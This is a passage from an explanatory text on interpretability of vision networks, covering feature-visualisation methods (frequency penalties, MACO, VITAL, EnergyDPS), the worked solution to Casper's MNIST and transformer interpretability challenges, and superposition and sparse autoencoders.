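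The direction objective can be used to visualise principal components. Setting *d* to a component's loadings produces an image that scores very high on that component. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so one should also make an image for −*d*. One can also set *d* to the direction of an arm in the plot. The generated image can then be plotted with the real ones, although its activations may lie far from the plane.

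*Feature Visualization* combines a unit for black-and-white images with a unit for mosaics, and gets a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions also seemed interpretable often, but not always, and less often than single units. A meaningful picture therefore does little to distinguish a direction from a random one.

For classes, one has to choose between logits and probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues give the gradient of a class probability as

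*∂pₖ/∂x = pₖ (∂zₖ/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x)*

The expression in brackets raises the logit of class *k* and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. An image can therefore become a more probable "ladybird" by containing less of everything else, which is why Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use logits. The factor *pₖ* in front of the brackets can also make the first steps tiny, since it may start at about 0.001 in a network with 1,000 classes. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes this factor. Nguyen and colleagues report that this works well, but *Feature Visualization* found an equivalent objective no better than plain logits.

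Logits also have a drawback, because an image that raises one may raise others even more. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the hartebeest and the impala, two antelopes so alike that an image optimised for one is likely to activate the output for the other. They suggest maximising one output while minimising the other to see how a network tells the two animals apart.

In a network with only two classes, this means maximising the logit difference. The probability of class 1 depends only on *z₁ − z₀*, so the gradients of the difference, the probability and its logarithm point in the same direction and differ only in length. The difference is the most convenient to maximise because the gradient of the probability includes the factor *p₁(1 − p₁)*, which falls below 0.00005 once the difference reaches 10. The class 1 logit alone is a poor choice because an image could raise both logits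 equally and leave the probability unchanged.

### Suppressing the noise

Without further constraints, an image optimised to activate a unit in a deep network usually looks like static, with brightness and colour changing sharply from one pixel to the next. These sharp changes are called high frequencies. They appear partly because many tiny changes add up. If a unit has 784 input pixels whose weights average 0.05 in absolute value, changing each pixel by 0.1, up or down to match the sign of its weight, raises the activation by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 3.9. The change would look like faint noise. Adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them, rely on the same effect.

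The network's architecture also contributes to the noise. A convolution that moves its grid two pixels at a time can cover some pixels more often than others, and max pooling passes the gradient back only to the largest value in each block. According to *Feature Visualization*, such operations create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which then build up in the image. The paper offers this explanation tentatively and states that nobody fully understands why the noise forms.

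*Frequency penalties* subtract a measure of roughness, *R(x)*, from the objective, so the optimisation maximises *a(x) − λR(x)*. A common measure is total variation, which sums the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly at each step has a similar effect. Both methods weaken real edges, which is a serious problem for a network that recognises pen strokes. A bilateral filter reduces the damage by smoothing flat areas while preserving edges. The weight *λ* needs tuning because the image stays noisy if it is too low and becomes blurred if it is too high.

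*Random transformations* shift, rotate or scale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes can build up. Stripes one pixel wide are inverted when they move by one pixel, so their contributions tend to cancel out over many random shifts. A stroke four pixels wide still mostly overlaps with itself after the same shift. The drawback is that the image shows position less precisely, even if the unit is sensitive to it. *Feature Visualization* shifted its images by up to 16 pixels and then by up to 8 more, enough to move most of a 28 by 28 digit out of view. Shifts of one or two pixels are enough for images of that size.

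*Fourier parameterisation* uses the Fourier transform to represent the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The optimiser adjusts a coefficient for each wave rather than adjusting pixels directly. Each coefficient is multiplied by a scale that falls as the frequency rises, and the results are converted into pixels. The scale affects both the gradient and the conversion, so the speed at which a wave grows depends on the square of its scale. If the scale is one divided by the frequency, a wave with ten times the frequency grows a hundred times more slowly. Fine detail can still form if the gradient consistently points towards it.

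Colours need similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. *Feature Visualization* measured these correlations in the training images and optimised three uncorrelated combinations of the colour values instead. The resulting images looked better and developed faster, but the paper did not establish whether the new representation only sped up the search or also led to different images.

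The scaling is essential. Apart from a constant factor, the Fourier transform is a rotation, so plain gradient ascent on unscaled coefficients takes the same steps as gradient ascent on pixels. Zhu and Cangelosi claim that representing the image by its Fourier coefficients inherently suppresses high-frequency artefacts, but the algorithm they give doesn't scale them. Their clean images are more likely due to their random transformations.

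*Learned priors* restrict the search to images that look real. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, a generator network turns a short code into an image, and the optimisation adjusts the code instead of the pixels. The images look almost real, but it's hard to tell which details come from the generator and which from the network under study. But when Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, the generator, which had learned from normal photographs, still produced images with the swapped colours. So a generator can depict some unnatural features, but the method can't reveal a pattern that the generator can't draw.

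A *diversity term* deals with a different problem, which is that a single image shows only one of the things that activate a unit. Starting again from new noise often doesn't help, since many starts lead to similar images. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimises several images together and penalises similarity between them. For each image, it multiplies every pair of channel maps in a layer position by position and adds up the products:

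*Gᵢⱼ = Σ hᵢ(u, v) hⱼ(u, v)*

The sum runs over all positions *(u, v)*. The penalty is the cosine similarity between the resulting tables *G* of different images. Because the sum discards position, moving a pattern to another corner changes *G* little, so the images have to differ in content to lower the penalty.

For one unit in InceptionV1, the ordinary optimised image suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. Adding a diversity term produced some images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds to fur texture instead. Real images supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The term can also reveal a polysemantic unit, such as one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. But it can introduce unrelated details, and Nguyen and colleagues note that it is not obvious how different the images should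 be, or by what measure.

For a small digit network, clipping, slight shifts and a weak smoothness penalty are a reasonable start. Repeating the run with a different penalty is useful because any detail that disappears may come from the settings rather than the unit.

### Using real images instead

Finding the dataset images that most activate a unit takes much less computation than optimising an image. After a principal component analysis, the activations are already available, so one only needs to sort the unit's column and look at the top images. These images are realistic, and finding them doesn't involve choosing penalties or step sizes. Dataset images can also be selected at any level of activation, whereas optimisation normally produces only an extreme case.

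Real images are hard to interpret mainly because they contain many things at once. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, it could be responding to either. Erhan and colleagues also saw no clear rule for how many examples to keep or how to work out what they have in common. The top nine may show only one of several patterns that activate the unit, and the most informative image may not be in the dataset at all. For example, a unit with the inverse template above would respond most to a black bar on a white background. MNIST digits are white strokes on black, so the unit's top examples would be digits with a lot of white outside the bar, and the template would be hard to infer from them.

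Optimised images can reveal that a network relies on a misleading correlation. Nguyen and colleagues optimised images to make a captioning network output a sentence about a bird sitting on a branch. The images showed branches and trees, but no birds. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph, and the network still described a bird. The top dataset examples would probably have shown birds on branches, making the problem hard to notice. Optimisation also works without the training images, which may be unavailable.

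Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, criticise both approaches. They argue that selecting images above an activation threshold favours those just above it, so a small change in the threshold can change the apparent meaning of the unit. Optimisation has the opposite fault, since it finds a "super-stimulus" that may be nothing like the images that normally activate the unit. The objection to thresholds applies less to the top four images out of a million, which are well above most of the others, but four such extreme images may not be typical. Taking real images from several levels of activation avoids much of this and takes almost no extra work.

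### Methods since 2023

The Fourier method works less well on newer and deeper networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used it to visualise the classes of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On average, the resulting images had far more high-frequency energy than real photographs. The researchers didn't see this in older networks.

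Each wave in an image's Fourier transform has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks lie. Their method, MACO, fixes each magnitude at its average over ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and optimises only the phases. They chose this split because people recognise objects mainly from phase. It halves the number of values to optimise, and the method needs only two random changes per step, a crop and added noise.

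Fel and colleagues compared 500 class images per method on three networks. They measured plausibility as the distance from real images of the class in the network's own layers, so lower scores are better. MACO scored 1,097 to 1,473, and the Fourier method scored 1,815 to 1,837. Six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 48 to 97 per cent of MACO's images and 20 to 64 per cent of the Fourier method's. In a test with 174 people, MACO's images were also more helpful for predicting which of two pictures would activate a unit.

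The more natural images did not activate the outputs more strongly. On one network, removing the random crop and the noise from MACO raised the average logit from about 5 to 11.7, but made the images much less realistic. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that showing what a network responds to, including misleading cues, may require images with an unnatural mix of frequencies. MACO can't produce such images. With magnitudes from photographs, it couldn't even produce the black-and-white template from the one-layer example, so for a digit network the magnitudes should at least come from digits.

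*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) generates an image whose activations resemble those of a set of reference images, instead of maximising the activation. For a class, the references are random images of that class. For a unit in an earlier layer, they are the patches of real images that activate it most. In each channel, VITAL sorts the activations of the generated image and of the references by size, then reduces the differences between values of the same rank. If real images activate a channel in only a few places, an image that repeats the pattern everywhere will match them poorly.

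This could also copy irrelevant background, such as grass if it appears in all the references for a unit that detects beaks. For units in earlier layers, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target unit. The results below are for class images from ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. CLIP is a separate model that matches images with text, and FID measures the distance between the generated and real images in a network's embeddings (lower is closer). DeepInversion is an earlier method that combines feature statistics with maximising the class output.

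| Images | Correct according to ResNet50 | Correct according to CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Real images | – | 69.1% | – |

VITAL had the best CLIP accuracy on all five networks that Görgün and colleagues tested, and 58 participants also rated its images higher. But the comparison somewhat favours VITAL, because it directly optimises similarity to real images, which is much the same thing that FID measures. MACO's low scores are also hard to reconcile with Fel and colleagues' original results, in which other classifiers recognised 82 to 97 per cent of its images from a related network. Görgün and colleagues ran MACO at 224 by 224 pixels, while Fel and colleagues made images of 512 by 512, which may explain part of the gap.

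For units in earlier layers, VITAL uses top dataset examples as its references. Its image is therefore a filtered summary of those examples, so agreement between the image and the examples is not independent evidence. Like the other methods, VITAL has trouble with complex spatial arrangements, which is unsurprising because sorting the activations discards their positions. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to generate a class image, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO, and two to three minutes to generate an image for a unit in an earlier layer.

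EnergyDPS, which Zhou and colleagues published in May 2026, uses a diffusion model as a learned prior. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it gradually, having learned from real images what to remove. At each step, EnergyDPS predicts the finished image, calculates how to increase the target activation on it, and nudges the process in that direction. The aim is to produce samples from the distribution

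*q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))*

where *p(x)* is the probability of a natural image, *s(x)* is the activation and *β* sets the strength of the nudge. With *β* = 1, an image whose activation is higher by 2 becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to the other. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The method therefore gives a range of images that combine realism with high activation, instead of a single extreme.

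Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, an image model from Meta that learns without labels. They generated images for the features of a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites embeddings as a few active features from a large learned set. They compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer, which guides a diffusion model through text prompts. They tuned each method to reach similar average activations on 100 randomly chosen features (16.2 for EnergyDPS, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer). On QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. On NRQM, another quality measure, EnergyDPS scored 6.78, DiffExplainer 6.75 and MACO 4.49. Four people and two AI models also gave the EnergyDPS images the highest average ratings for showing a clear common theme.

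Matching the activations makes this a fairer test than comparing appearance alone, but the two automatic measures give higher scores to good-looking images, which a diffusion model tends to produce for any target. Zhou and colleagues didn't include VITAL in the experiment. They acknowledge that the natural-image prior can hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network, and that EnergyDPS is slower and needs more memory than direct optimisation. For a network whose units may respond to unnatural patterns such as an inverted digit, the older methods are also less likely to exclude the pattern a unit responds to.

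## A first pass on a digit classifier, from plot to hypothesis

In February 2023, Casper released two trained networks, one for digits and one for pairs of numbers, and challenged researchers to recover the rule behind each. He had complained that interpretability researchers tend to pick their own models and tasks, often because an explanation looks achievable. He calls this "streetlight interpretability", after the man who searches for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn reverse engineered the digit network. Their solution is more informative than most small examples because they did not choose the network themselves.

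### The challenge

For the digit network, Casper made up a rule that splits MNIST into two classes of roughly equal size. He trained the network on 50,000 images labelled by this rule, then published the network but withheld the labels. Entrants could download the MNIST images, but their only evidence of the rule was the network's outputs.

Casper gave four hints: the labels were binary, the network classified 95.58 per cent of the test images correctly, one sentence could describe the rule, and image number 6 in the dataset, a handwritten "1", might help. To win, an entrant had to supply the rule, which could be found by any method, and a justified account of how the network applied it.

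The network mislabels about 4.4 per cent of images, so even the true rule would agree with it on only about 96 per cent. A proposed rule that did much better would have to reproduce the network's mistakes as well. Casper considered these mistakes part of the point, because networks in practical use rarely learn a rule exactly.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked on both networks during a hackathon. They estimate about 24 working hours for each, plus a few days in which Heimersheim ran interventions and wrote up the results. Their write-ups leave out most of the wrong turns, so the steps below look more direct than the work was.

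### A V in the 200-unit layer

The solution Heimersheim posted as StefanHex on 9 May 2023 starts from the logit-difference direction in the 200-unit layer. He and Hobbhahn then computed the layer's principal components and plotted the images on the top two, coloured by class.

These two components accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance. The points lay along two straight lines that formed a V, with the class 0 images at the corner and the class 1 images along both arms.

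The first component gave an image's position across the V. The corner was at about −2, with lower scores on the left arm and higher scores on the right. Scores on a component average zero, so the right arm must hold more images than the left, or its images must lie further from the corner. The second component measured distance from the corner, which roughly indicated the class.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the arms mattered more than the components. They fitted a line to each arm with linear regression and used those two directions from then on. They also drew the logit-difference direction as an arrow and report that it pointed down towards the corner, as they expected. With the difference taken as class 1 minus class 0, it should point up, away from the class 0 images, so the arrow probably has the opposite sign, though this doesn't affect the rest of the analysis.

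### Pictures of directions and pictures of units

The plot showed that an image could end up in class 1 in two ways, but not what they were. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn therefore generated images for the logit difference, the two components and the two arms, but none was very clear, and they don't explain why.

The picture for the logit difference is probably unclear because the logit difference increases along both arms. An optimisation that starts from noise can therefore climb towards either of two opposite patterns and may end up with a mixture. The arms' unclear pictures are harder to explain, since each arm is mostly a sum of similar units and shouldn't have this problem.

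Next, they generated one image for each of the 200 units, and two kinds stood out. One kind showed a "1" with some stripes. The other showed the same shape with the sign reversed, so its pixel values were low where the first kind's were high.

The loadings connected these pictures to the plot. A few units had most of the weight in the components and the arms, and these were the units whose pictures showed the two shapes. Units with positive loadings on both components pointed along the right arm, and their pictures showed a "1". Units with a negative loading on the first component and a positive one on the second pointed along the left arm, and their pictures showed an inverted "1". Heimersheim and Hobbhahn listed the 15 strongest units of each kind and found the same split in the weights of the arm directions.

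This match is better evidence than the pictures or the plot alone. The loadings depend on how real digits spread out in the layer, while the pictures are made from gradients without using the dataset. If the pictures were artefacts of the optimisation, we wouldn't expect them to group by arm.

Kola Ayonrinde pointed out that every unit pushes the logit difference towards class 1 when its contribution is weighted by its typical activation. One would normally expect some units to favour class 0 and others class 1. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn took this as a hint that class 0 is everything that isn't class 1, which fits its position at the corner.

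### The clue and a false lead

The pictures suggested that the right arm measured resemblance to a "1", and Casper's clue was a "1". When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn added the clue to the plot, it was the furthest point out on the right arm. About a tenth of MNIST's 60,000 training images are 1s, so if the arm had measured resemblance to 1s in general, any of thousands of other images could have been furthest out. The clue's position therefore suggested that this particular image was the template.

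They tried to interpret the left arm the same way. Its furthest image was a "0", number 22,752 in the dataset, but this didn't explain the arm. It would be wrong to conclude that the network separates 1s and 0s from the other eight digits.

The pictures of the left-arm units showed an inverted "1", not a "0". MNIST contains nothing like an inverted "1", so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn eventually made one by subtracting each of the clue's pixels from 1. When they ran this image through the network, it matched the direction of the left arm perfectly.

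This explains the "0", which has a lot of white where the clue is black and is mostly black in the middle, where a "1" has its stroke. It is about as close to an inverted "1" as a handwritten digit gets. The top dataset example did activate the units strongly, but it was a poor guide to why they activated.

### Fitting a rule

To turn the two templates into a rule, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn searched by trial and error for a number, calculated from the image alone, that would predict the network's answer. They judged each candidate with two plots. A histogram showed whether the candidate separated the two classes, and a scatter plot against the first component showed how closely it followed a quantity inside the network. The histogram was closer to the aim of the challenge, but it used only a yes or no for each image. The scatter plot was more useful for comparing ideas because it also showed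 small improvements.

The best candidate was the image's similarity to the clue minus its similarity to the inverted clue. To measure similarity, they multiplied the two images pixel by pixel and added up the products. For an image *x* and clue *c*, this gives

*Σxc − Σx(1 − c) = 2Σx(c − ½)*

Apart from the factor of two, the candidate is the dot product of the image with the clue after subtracting ½ from each of the clue's pixels. This is the same calculation that a simple template unit performs. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's final rule assigns an image to class 0 if

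*−17305 < Σx(c − ½) < −7762*

and to class 1 if the value is on either side of this band. About 17,000 images lie above the band, 14,000 below it and 29,000 inside it. The summary at the top of their post gives class 0 for both outcomes, but this is a slip, and the figures that follow it give the rule correctly.

The rule agrees with the network on 96.2 per cent of images. Since the network is only 95.6 per cent accurate, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't expect to find a better simple rule. That's reasonable, but the two percentages alone don't show that the rule is correct. If both were measured on the same images, the fitted rule could differ from the true one on anywhere from 0.6 to 8.2 per cent of them, depending on how much the network's disagreements with each rule overlap.

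If the image's 784 pixels ran from 0 to 1, the dot product could never fall below −392. Both thresholds are below that, so the image's pixels must run from 0 to 255, while the clue's run from 0 to 1. Dividing the thresholds by 255 makes them easier to interpret and gives −67.9 and −30.4. If the clue is treated as pure black and white, a white pixel on its stroke adds ½ to the total and a white pixel anywhere else subtracts ½. Class 0 therefore contains the images in which the white off the stroke exceeds the white on it by the equivalent of about 61 to 136 fully white pixels.

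This makes "similar to a 1" a rather loose description. An all-black image has a dot product of 0, which is above the band, so the rule groups it with the 1s. Thinly drawn digits of any kind also tend to land above the band, because they have little white in the areas that lower the dot product. Fewer than 7,000 of the 60,000 training images are 1s, so most of the 17,000 images above the band must be other digits. Thick strokes push most digits towards the inverted "1".

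The rule also explains the V. The dot product is a single number, and class 1 contains both its high and its low values. A ReLU unit that takes a weighted sum of this number and a constant can respond at one end of the scale but not at both, so the network needs at least one unit for each end. Let *D* be the white off the stroke minus the white on it, measured in full pixels, and take a made-up layer of two units:

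*A = max(0, 61 − D)*

*B = max(0, D − 136)*

An image with *D* = 20 has the activations (41, 0), one with *D* = 100 has (0, 0), and one with *D* = 200 has (0, 64). As *D* increases, the point moves in along one arm, stays at the corner, and then moves out along the other. The two arms therefore correspond to low and high values of the same property. The real units may switch on less abruptly, but the same arrangement would produce the same shape.

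Heimersheim and Hobbhahn don't report either of two easy controls, a plot of the raw pixels and a plot from an untrained copy of the network. Because the dot product is a weighted sum of pixels, the raw pixels' leading components may already place class 0 in a band between two regions of class 1. The network's layers would still be responsible for the fold that lets a single cut separate the classes.

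### The true rule

Casper's rule used L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. An image was in class 1 if its distance from the clue was small or large, and in class 0 if the distance was in between. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found the right image and the right form of rule, but used a different measure of similarity. Neither they nor Casper explain why this made so little difference. The following short derivation is not from their posts.

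Suppose that the clue is purely black and white and that the image's pixels lie between 0 and 1. Where the clue is black, *c* = 0 and the difference |*x − c*| is *x*. Where it is white, *c* = 1 and the difference is 1 − *x*. One formula covers both cases:

*|x − c| = c − 2x(c − ½)*

Adding this up over all the pixels gives

*L1 distance = Σc − 2Σx(c − ½)*

For example, if a two-pixel clue is *c* = (1, 0) and an image is *x* = (0.8, 0.3), the distance calculated directly is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. In the formula, *Σc* is 1 and the dot product is 0.8 × ½ − 0.3 × ½ = 0.25, so the distance is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

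The term *Σc* is the same for every image, so the distance falls by 2 whenever the dot product rises by 1. Each band of dot products therefore corresponds to a band of distances. The table shows this for an invented clue with 60 white pixels, using the fitted thresholds. Class 0 covers dot products from −67.9 to −30.4, or distances from 120.9 to 195.7.

| Image | White pixels on the stroke | White pixels off the stroke | Dot product | L1 distance | Class |
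|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clue | 60 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| All black | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 1 |
| An average digit | 10 | 90 | −40 | 140 | 0 |
| A thick "0" | 5 | 155 | −75 | 210 | 1 |
| The inverted clue | 0 | 724 | −362 | 784 | 1 |

The real clue is greyscale, because MNIST strokes have soft edges, so the formula is no longer exact. For each pixel, it overstates the distance by

*2 × min(c(1 − x), x(1 − c))*

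This is zero unless the pixel is grey in both the clue and the image, and it is never more than ½. The error is largest for images whose strokes have soft edges in the same places as the clue's. For example, the clue's true distance from itself is 0, but the formula gives *2Σc(1 − c)*. Such images are usually well inside the near group, where a small error doesn't change the class. If an image close to a threshold shares ten grey pixels with the clue, the error is at most 5, while the band is about 75 wide. Fitting the thresholds to the data also absorbs any error that all the images share.

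Tests on ordinary digits can therefore hardly distinguish between the two rules. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes the general problem that causal scrubbing can't distinguish between extensionally equivalent hypotheses, which give the same result for every input. The two rules here are only approximately equivalent, but they're close enough to cause the same problem. Although Casper used L1 distance to produce the labels, the dot product may even describe the network better, because the network's layers compute weighted sums.

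By this stage, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had proposed that 48 of the layer's units detect the clue, 31 detect the inverted clue and the other 121 do nothing useful. They thought the network answers class 1 if either group of detectors is active enough. The dot product predicts which group should be active for a given image, so their hypothesis also predicts which activations one can replace without changing the answer. When Heimersheim later made all the replacements the hypothesis allowed, 93 to 94 per cent of the network's answers stayed the same.

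### How much the clue gave away

Casper regrets providing the clue because it enabled one person to find the labelling rule by playing with the model, without any mechanistic interpretability. He is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the clue, but nobody can check that now.

The clue gave them the exact template. It also meant they had already seen a "1" before they looked through 200 rough pictures, which may have made the shape easier to recognise. But the clue didn't suggest an inverted "1", and the inverted "1"'s position at the end of the right arm was a measurement that didn't depend on visual judgement.

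Recovering the rule is therefore weak evidence that the tools were necessary. Better evidence would come from comparing people who have the tools with people who see only the network's answers. *Pando* (2026) makes a similar comparison for language models. It fine-tunes each model to follow a secret decision tree over ten named fields. Every agent receives the same ten random inputs with the model's answers, and some also receive an interpretability method's output for those inputs. The agents then predict the model's answers to new inputs, and the difference in accuracy between the two groups measures what the method adds.

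Casper's challenge had no comparison group, but it required a mechanism as well as a rule. Somebody who saw only the network's outputs might work out that distance from a particular "1" matters, but not that the network has separate groups of units for the near and far images.

The number of failed attempts is unknown. Several people told Casper that they had got stuck on one or both of the challenges, and others may have given up without telling him. The rule is evidently much easier to recognise than to find. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* reports that its author had suspected that one class contained images slanting slightly from top left to bottom right, and was extremely confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn were right after reading the first paragraph of their summary.

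The rule also suited these tools, though Casper didn't choose it for that reason. It compares each image with a template, and the image that most activates a template unit is the template itself. With a rule based on the number of closed loops in a digit, there would have been no single picture to find.

### The transformer challenge

Casper used a less convenient rule to label the data for his other network. This network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind most language models. It takes two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1. The rule is a short program that adds and subtracts points according to several conditions, such as whether *x²* is less than 200√*y*, and sets the label by the sign of the total. Casper trained the network on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it classified 97.27 per cent of the other half correctly.

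Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also used principal component analysis to plot the activations just after the attention step, which combines information from the two numbers, and found the classes already clearly separated. Two directions were enough to describe the boundary. The network outputs 1 if a pair is past a threshold on both directions, and this rule reproduced 97.4 per cent of its outputs.

They then fixed the attention step at its average behaviour, so that each input number always contributed the same amount along each direction. This reduced the network to four lists of numbers that work like a lookup table. The lists and the two thresholds reproduced 91.5 per cent of the full network's answers.

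This account doesn't include Casper's conditions. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that nobody could feasibly recover them from the network, because it had never learned them. It had mostly memorised the training pairs in compressed form and labelled new pairs by interpolating between them. Casper found the argument convincing and declared the challenge solved, with a caveat.

They disagree about what follows from this. Casper sees the result as a counterexample to the idea that networks learn neat programs, and expects detailed explanations of larger, unselected models to make very limited progress. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn don't regard it as a loss for interpretability, because they wanted to know what the network does and doubt that the original rule would help anyone predict its behaviour. They are right if the goal is to reverse engineer the network. Casper's objection is stronger against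 "microscope AI", the hope that people could learn about the world by studying what a network has learned about it. Two toy networks are weak evidence for a general conclusion either way, particularly since the digit network did learn something close to its rule.

The transformer also has a rival explanation. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2* arranges the possible pairs in a grid, with one row for each value of the first number, and proposes that the network learns a pattern for each row. For example, some neurons push the right-hand part of a row towards 1, while others push the left-hand part towards 0. Four deliberately chosen neurons out of 1,024 reproduced 98.7 per cent of the network's answers.

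To some extent, the two accounts describe different parts of the network, since Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concentrated on the activations that enter this layer of neurons. But they conflict over attention, where Heimersheim and Hobbhahn expected to find nothing interesting. The attention step has eight parallel parts, called heads. Fixing all eight at their average behaviour preserved 92.9 per cent of the network's answers. Leaving one head free raised this to 97.1 per cent, so that head accounts for more than half of the 7.1-point drop. Casper also found the new account compelling and called its differences from the earlier one an interesting case study, but its author warned that it might not be even partially correct.

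Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* continues this kind of puzzle on small networks, with a new toy model each month except during a summer break. Casper wanted later challenges to be harder and more realistic, and his next competition used a classifier trained on ImageNet. He and his colleagues had planted trojans in it, hidden faults that a particular trigger in the image sets off. Entrants had to produce pictures that would help people identify the triggers. With the best existing method, people chose the right trigger from eight options 49 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for guessing. The competition ended in March 2024, and MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries, one of which set a new record.

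## Applying the tools to large vision models

The digit classifier was unusually easy to summarise because one number calculated from the image predicted nearly all its answers, and the useful units in its last hidden layer responded to just two templates. An ImageNet classifier has no comparable rule. It distinguishes 1,000 classes, including about a hundred breeds of dog, and every pair of classes has its own logit difference. Two principal components can show only a small part of how the images differ. The model also has far too many units to look through one by one, and many of them have no simple description.

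### Units that respond to unrelated things

The best-known example is unit 55 in mixed4e, one of the later layers of InceptionV1. When *Feature Visualization* applied a diversity term to this unit, the images showed cats, foxes and cars. Three years later, Olah and colleagues wrote that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The two lists don't quite match, so the description depends partly on who interprets the images. Olah and colleagues rejected the possibility that cats and cars share some property people overlook, because the images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common pattern.

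A unit can have several different pictures without being polysemantic. Diverse images for unit 9 in mixed5a show several kinds of ball, and another InceptionV1 unit responds to dog heads facing left or right. Each of these units covers several versions of one thing. Unit 55 is polysemantic, which makes its connections hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

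Olah and colleagues propose *superposition* as the cause, in which a layer stores more properties than it has units by spreading each property over several units. Their evidence comes from the car detector in mixed4c. The next layer has no equally clean car unit, and the car signal goes to several units that mostly respond to dogs. Since cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell them apart. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*.

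A made-up layer of three units shows how this can work. Suppose that three breeds of dog give the activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a car gives (1, 1, 1). Every unit is now polysemantic, because it responds to one breed and to cars. The next layer can nevertheless recover all four properties. For cars and the first breed, it can compute

*car = max(0, h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2)*

*breed 1 = max(0, h₁ − h₂ − h₃)*

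Each formula gives 1 for its own kind of image and 0 for the other three. If a car and a dog of the first breed appear together and their activations add up to (2, 1, 1), the car formula gives 2 and the breed formula gives 0. The scheme therefore works only for things that rarely occur together.

In the car circuit, InceptionV1 mixes a clean car signal into units that also have other uses. Olah and colleagues explain this as a way to save units, but they present that explanation as an inference.

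### Directions to visualise instead of units

If properties lie along mixtures of units, one could visualise mixtures instead of single units. Random mixtures, called random directions, are the easiest to produce, but they are mainly useful as a baseline. *Feature Visualization* cites one earlier study that found random directions as meaningful as single units and another that found them meaningful less often. Its own examples of random directions can't show which study is right, because they were hand-picked for being interpretable.

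Principal components at least depend on the data, but they can't separate properties in superposition. If the four kinds of image in the three-unit example are equally common, each unit has a variance of ¼ and every covariance is zero, so all directions explain the same variance and the components are arbitrary. If cars make up 40 per cent of the images and each breed 20 per cent, the first component is (1, 1, 1)/√3, the car direction. The other components have to be perpendicular to it, and no breed's direction is, so none of them can match a breed. The layer also has only three components for four properties.

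A sparse autoencoder has neither restriction. In the common TopK version, it turns an embedding *x* into a list of feature activations *z*, then uses *z* to rebuild the embedding:

*z = TopK(W₁(x − b))*

*x̂ = W₂z + b*

TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices and *b* to make *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. Each column of *W₂* is the direction of one feature. Features can far outnumber units, and their directions need not be perpendicular. In the three-unit layer, an autoencoder with four features could represent each image with only one feature active.

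In real networks, people do find these features easier to interpret than single units. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on labelled images. For each layer, the researchers rated a mix of 640 pictures of features and single units without knowing which was which. They gave 1 for a clear pattern, 0.5 for a doubtful one and 0 for none. Sixteen students from outside the field repeated the ratings. Both groups scored the features higher in every layer.

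This is good evidence that the features look more coherent than units, but it doesn't show that the network uses them. Collecting the same ratings on an untrained transformer would help show how much of the coherence comes from training. The autoencoders also lose part of the embedding, which then doesn't appear in any picture. The researchers accepted any autoencoder with a reconstruction error below 15 per cent. Training took 12 to 14 hours per model on one graphics card, far more than a principal component analysis needs.

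Principal components are useful for an overview of a layer, and autoencoder features for a list of things to examine. Individual units are still worth checking first, because they need no preparation and some respond to a single concept. Optimisation can visualise any of these directions, as well as the transcoder features used to test EnergyDPS.

### Curve detectors

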